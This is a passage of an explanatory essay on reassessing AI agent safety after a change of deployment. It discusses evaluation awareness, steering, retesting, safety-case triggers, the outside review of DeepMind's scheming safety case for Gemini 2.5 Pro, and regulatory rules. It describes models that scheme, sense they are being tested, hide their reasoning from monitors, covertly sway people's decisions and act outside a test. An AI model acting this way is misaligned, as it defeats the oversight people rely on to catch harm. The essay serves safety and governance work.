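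Researchers can examine this premise by changing how real a test looks, as Anthropic did when it reran the Mythos 5 incident. Adding signs that the target was real changed what the model said about its situation but not how often it acted outside the test. This result comes from one unusual incident and doesn't show that awareness of being tested is harmless elsewhere. A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident.

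Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

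Another method is steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity while it runs. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's team used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to counter evaluation awareness, the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the model behaves worse without that suspicion, its original score overstated how well it behaves. But steering can damage a model. When Gupta and colleagues steered models strongly enough to prevent nearly all unsafe tool calls, the models also stopped making harmless ones or wrote poorer answers. A change in behaviour after steering may therefore have causes other than the intended one.

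### What to test again after a move

Models' safety rankings seem to carry over better than their scores, at least from one kind of work to another. On OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 was the safest model and GPT-5.1 the most vulnerable in all five professions that Wei and colleagues simulated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise had the best score in every field that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, but that score ranged from 98% in human resources to 49% in managing computer systems. A good record in other settings is a sound reason to try one model before another, but it is a poor estimate of how often that model will do harm in the new setting, especially if the new setting adds tools or uses different scaffolding.

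New tests can supply that estimate if they reproduce what the move changed:

| What the move changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The tools | Harmful and harmless requests with the tools connected, scoring what the agent does as well as what it writes |
| The scaffolding or system prompt | The same tasks in the exact configuration the new operator will use, several times each |
| Who can send the agent material | New attacks written for this agent, not only those in published benchmarks |
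| The kind of work | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds, and dilemmas unlike those in its training |
| How closely the work resembles a test | Pairs of runs that differ only in how real they look |

The harmless requests matter because an agent that does nothing will pass any test of harm. The tests also have to be isolated from real systems as carefully as any other dangerous test.

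A small retest is enough to reveal a large change. In the design office's risk formula, the agent followed 5% of harmful instructions on the laptop and 20% on the server once senders had adapted. With 100 such instructions in each setting, the office would expect about 5 failures on the laptop and 20 on the server, which are easy to tell apart.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more runs. If the agent followed none of 300 harmful instructions, it could still follow about 1% of them in the long run, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials. On the server, where one task in ten contains a harmful instruction and the agent has full authority, a 1% rate would mean harm in 1 task out of 1,000, ten times the office's limit. If the office also restricted the agent's permissions so that following a harmful instruction did damage in only 1 case out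 of 100, the same test result would be consistent with a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000 tasks, well within the limit.

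## When a safety argument has to be made again

Retesting an agent after a move helps only if someone realises the move matters. The design office copied its assistant to the server without retesting it, because everyone saw the copy as an installation job rather than a new safety decision. Safety engineers try to prevent this by writing down in advance which changes should prompt a review of the safety argument.

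### Five ways to catch a changed setting

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should maintain an AI system's safety case for as long as people use the system, because further training, new scaffolding or a new deployment context can quickly change what the system does. It recommends that the case describe the system and its environment, state how long the case holds, and set validity boundaries (conditions under which the case lapses) and re-evaluation triggers (events after which someone has to reassess it). Operators should then monitor the system in use and compare what they see with the case.

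The owner of the design office's assistant could have done all this on one page:

| Procedure | Entry in the assistant's safety case |
|---|---|
| Description of the system and its environment | The assistant, with its current model and tools, runs on the owner's laptop and uses her accounts |
| Validity boundary | The case lapses if anyone else can give the assistant instructions |
| Re-evaluation trigger | The owner reviews the case after a model update, a new tool or an action she had to cancel |
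| Expiry date | The case lapses after three months |
| Monitoring of assumptions | Each night a program compares the accounts that gave instructions with the list in the case |

Of these entries, the description and the validity boundary both rule out the copy to the server, but they only help if someone reads them before making the copy. The trigger would not have applied, because the owner listed new models and new tools but not new machines. The expiry date works even if nobody notices the copy, but if the copy is equally likely to happen at any point in the three months, the case will remain in force for about six and a half weeks afterwards on average.

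The nightly program could have raised the alarm on the first night, but only if the office copied it to the server along with the agent. If it stayed on the laptop, it would have kept reporting, correctly, that only the owner gave instructions there.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes measuring invalidation latency, the delay between a change and someone recognising that earlier evidence no longer applies. Auditors can measure it by deliberately making changes, such as editing a prompt, altering a tool's permissions or cutting off a source of logs, and timing the response. The office could add a harmless test account and see who notices.

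The delay matters because the agent keeps working until the change is noticed. In the office's risk formula, the assistant did harm in 1 out of 200 tasks on the server. If it performs 200 tasks a day (another invented number), the office should expect one harmful event for each day the change goes unnoticed, which comes to about one with the nightly check and about 45 with the expiry date alone.

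Dykstra also recommends that an agent's authority shrink automatically as the evidence supporting it weakens, and that the agent have no control over the logs, tests and approval rules people use to judge it. Dykstra calls these ideas a framework, not a completed method, and most of the proposed measures are still hard to quantify.

### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has three steps:

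1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation, such as how people deploy and oversee it.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0 and looked at every step for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. They published the results in April 2026.

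The reviewers praised the argument for making a clear main claim and avoiding the harder task of proving that the model has good intentions. They also praised the researchers for releasing their tests as open-source software and listing several possible defeaters themselves. They found the argument more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a leading model.

The researchers said that the case applied to "internal deployment" but didn't define the term. It could mean use by some teams at Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers considered it essential to know which, partly because the answer determines how much damage a failure could do. Wider use requires stronger evidence, since a model that writes code for Android, Chrome or Google's cloud can do far more harm than one that helps a single research group with its experiments.

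The first step of the argument also depends on what "internal" means. The researchers reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. But teams differ in how closely they check work, and the safety case leaves out who reviews the model's output, who can stop it and how fast. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which is another reason for doubt.

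The reviewers tested the first step further by looking for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both companies had ordinary oversight, and at each one a single bad change got through to a system with great reach.

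CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is a loss above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were also accidents, whereas the researchers were writing about a model that causes harm deliberately. Still, the examples show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change, and the first step relies on oversight catching it.

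Deployment can also add to a model's abilities. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic internal system, with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors. DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. In use, a model can learn a great deal about where it is running from prompts and stored memories, and scaffolding can link many harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

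The researchers expected their case to hold for "immediate successors" of the model within four months. The reviewers object that this limit is informal and isn't based on anything measurable. Planning, creativity and awareness of its surroundings make a model more useful, so during those months the developer was working to strengthen the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. In the original paper, the researchers say that the defeaters they listed are important but that the case should hold in the near future. In their defence, it isn't clear that anyone used the case to decide on a deployment. The company cited it in the model's documentation but described its work on misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, which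 are harsh for a research paper, and they say that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

### An explicit description of the setting

Barrett and Bloomfield, who both worked on the review, later examined with other colleagues whether a customer could reuse the DeepMind case. Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), uses a fictional company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write some of the robots' software.

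The case didn't transfer because DeepMind had made it for use inside Google, where it could assume certain oversight, but a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". An argument that depends on oversight is a control argument, even if it is called an inability argument. The thresholds also differed, because RobotCorp wanted to avoid any loss above $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

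RobotCorp therefore needed its own case, and Barrett and colleagues began it with a "system-in-context" description:

| Part of the description | RobotCorp's entry |
|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | The configured agent with its scaffold and permissions; checks on the code it writes; robot features that limit the harm from bad code; monitoring of the company's other systems |
| Environment that the case relies on but does not assure | The base agent as Google supplies it; the internet; the rest of the company; the law; the person who makes the decision |
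| Left to other safety cases | Harm from human malice; harm from the agent's honest mistakes |
| Changes during the period | Updates over three months, if each new configuration passes revalidation |

The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over those three months. Barrett and colleagues divide this limit into 1 in 20,000 for malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. They acknowledge that they haven't derived the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything.

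A change to the agent's model version, scaffold or permissions triggers re-evaluation at RobotCorp. The agent then loses the right to add code to the product and can only propose changes until it passes revalidation. This restriction is automatic, so nobody has to remember to reassess the safety case before the risk goes up. Similarly, OpenClaw's gateway won't start without authentication when an operator exposes it.

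But the trigger doesn't cover changes in who uses the agent, even though the description restricts it to the product development team. If a second department started using the agent with the same permissions, none of the three items would change and the agent would keep its rights. RobotCorp would notice this only if someone reread the description.

Barrett and colleagues also removed an assumption inherited from DeepMind, that oversight works as well on an AI as on an employee. They replaced it with a target that RobotCorp could test by planting harmful changes in the code and counting how many its checks catch. The test assumes an opponent who writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. The old assumption included nothing to measure, but RobotCorp can repeat this test if the company or its agent changes.

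An expiry date doesn't undo the work an agent has already done. RobotCorp's robots may still be running the agent's code years after the three months end. Suspending the agent stops it from writing new code but leaves the old code in customers' factories, so the safety case also provides for an audit of shipped products and, if necessary, a recall.

RobotCorp is fictional. A team of four worked on the scenario for twelve weeks, and most of the evidence in the case is marked "to be gathered". Barrett and colleagues concluded that the case could support a decision to pay for more safety work but not yet a decision to deploy the agent. The exercise shows what a careful description looks like and how much a customer has to work out alone. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply conditions of use with their models, as car-part suppliers do, and say that developers don't currently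 offer such safety cases.

### Objections to safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that a safety case should cover more than the decision to deploy, and they compare AI systems with aircraft engines to explain why. Engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one step. An AI developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has much less evidence that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as the initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

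Some of the work they criticise does discuss later stages. Buhl and colleagues briefly describe safety cases that engineers update throughout a system's life, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The York proposal faces a harder problem, because one company often designs an agent and another runs it. A safety case covering the whole life of the design office's assistant would need contributions from the model's developer, the assistant's developer and the office, and none of them controls the other two.

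The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that the objection applies to documents that merely confirm a decision.

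The reply is only partly convincing. A developer who wants to release a product has a motive to conclude that it is safe, however early it starts collecting evidence. The DeepMind reviewers mention this conflict of interest as a reason for outside review, and they set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. But without an argument, the next deployer can't tell which settings the test results cover. Greenblatt's objection therefore counts more against a developer's verdict on its own system than against a list of the conditions under which the system was tested.

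The RobotCorp exercise offers a little evidence that a finished document can hide poor understanding. The team members had written the case themselves, but they found gaps in their own understanding when they had to work out how a decision-maker would show that he or she understood it. Barrett and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people use AI to generate safety documents that read well.

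### What current rules require

Legal and company rules also contain triggers for reassessment, most of them tied to the release of a model.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for new models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer must carry out the code's risk management process at "major deployment decisions", for example before releasing a new model or making a "significant update". The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Signatories also recognise the importance of continuously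 assessing whether their safeguards work.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Large developers must separately send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). They must also review their general safety framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to it, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification".

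Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, the company deploys a model externally only after an acceptable assessment of its dangerous capabilities, according to the reviewers. Anthropic relies partly on a schedule. AINews reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review under certain conditions. Anthropic released that version in February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

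The table applies these rules to two changes, assuming that the model itself stays the same.

| Rule | First release of an internal model to outsiders | More users for a model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Triggers the process if the release puts a new model on the EU market | Matches neither of CSET's examples; continuous assessment of safeguards might catch it |
| SB 53 | Very probably requires a transparency report | Requires no new report; wider internal use may appear in the next summary |
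| Google DeepMind's framework | Requires a capability assessment first | Not an external deployment if the new users are inside the company |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Can appear in the next report, within six months | Can appear in the next report, if its authors know of the change |

All four rules deal with the first change better than the second. This makes sense because they are meant to prevent catastrophes from a handful of very capable models, and a model's abilities don't depend on how many people use it. But more users bring more attempts to misuse an agent, as the arithmetic about repeated attempts showed. And because the DeepMind case doesn't define "internal deployment", a lot can change without any external release.

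None of these rules would require anything of the design office, or of a hosting company that installs OpenClaw and rents it to many customers, because neither develops or supplies a model. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may apply to both.

### Who notices a change downstream

A change can go unnoticed because the people who know the assumptions and the people who make the change work for different companies. The developer of a model knows what its tests covered but may never learn that a customer has given an agent a second user or a new password. The customer may not know that the tests assumed only one user. The reverse also happens when a supplier updates a model without telling the companies that build on it.

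Lee and colleagues propose software that updates a safety case as new test and monitoring results arrive, and a shared registry where oversight bodies could trace changes between versions. The registry could help a regulator see what a government department changed in its AI system, but it would be little help in the case of the design office, which wouldn't think to register a new user.

For small deployers, a check in the software is more realistic. For example, the software could block a second user until the operator confirms the change. The check can't determine whether two partners trust each other, but it prompts the operator, who does know, to consider the question.

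### What reassessment costs

One round of comments on the DeepMind safety case took four person-months. Repeating that review every three months, the period RobotCorp chose, would take 16 person-months a year, or one and a third people working full time on a single system. If a safety case holds for four months and its review takes three, people can rely on the result for only one month. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, the first under version 3 of its policy, runs to more than 100 pages, and the company is scheduled to produce two to four such reports a year.

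Buhl and colleagues divide the effort into managing the risks and documenting the work. A developer that already manages its risks well should mostly have documentation left to do, and templates can reduce that. A good description of the system also saves effort. The reviewers write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the DeepMind case early and asked for the missing descriptions before studying the rest. For the design office, the one-page table and the nightly program might take a day's work.

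If every "substantial" change requires months of work to remake the safety argument, a team under pressure has a reason to call its change minor. Triggers that a program can check, such as a different model version, leave less room for this than words like "significant" and "material".

### Evidence that it prevents harm

There is little direct evidence that reassessment prevents accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that the nature of risk makes this hard to demonstrate. Suppose 1 agent in 100 causes a serious incident each year, and regular reassessment halves that rate. If a study followed 200 agents with reassessment and 200 without it for a year, the expected number of incidents would be one in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

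Reviews do find gaps in safety arguments. The six reviewers identified concerns that DeepMind's researchers had not listed, and the RobotCorp team found that a case it had hoped to reuse didn't apply. But neither exercise could show that anyone avoided harm as a result.

The failures of 2026 provide some indirect evidence. A rule requiring a new decision for each more capable model would have forced the UK's AI Security Institute to reconsider its test agents' internet access before July, though it might still have left the connection open.
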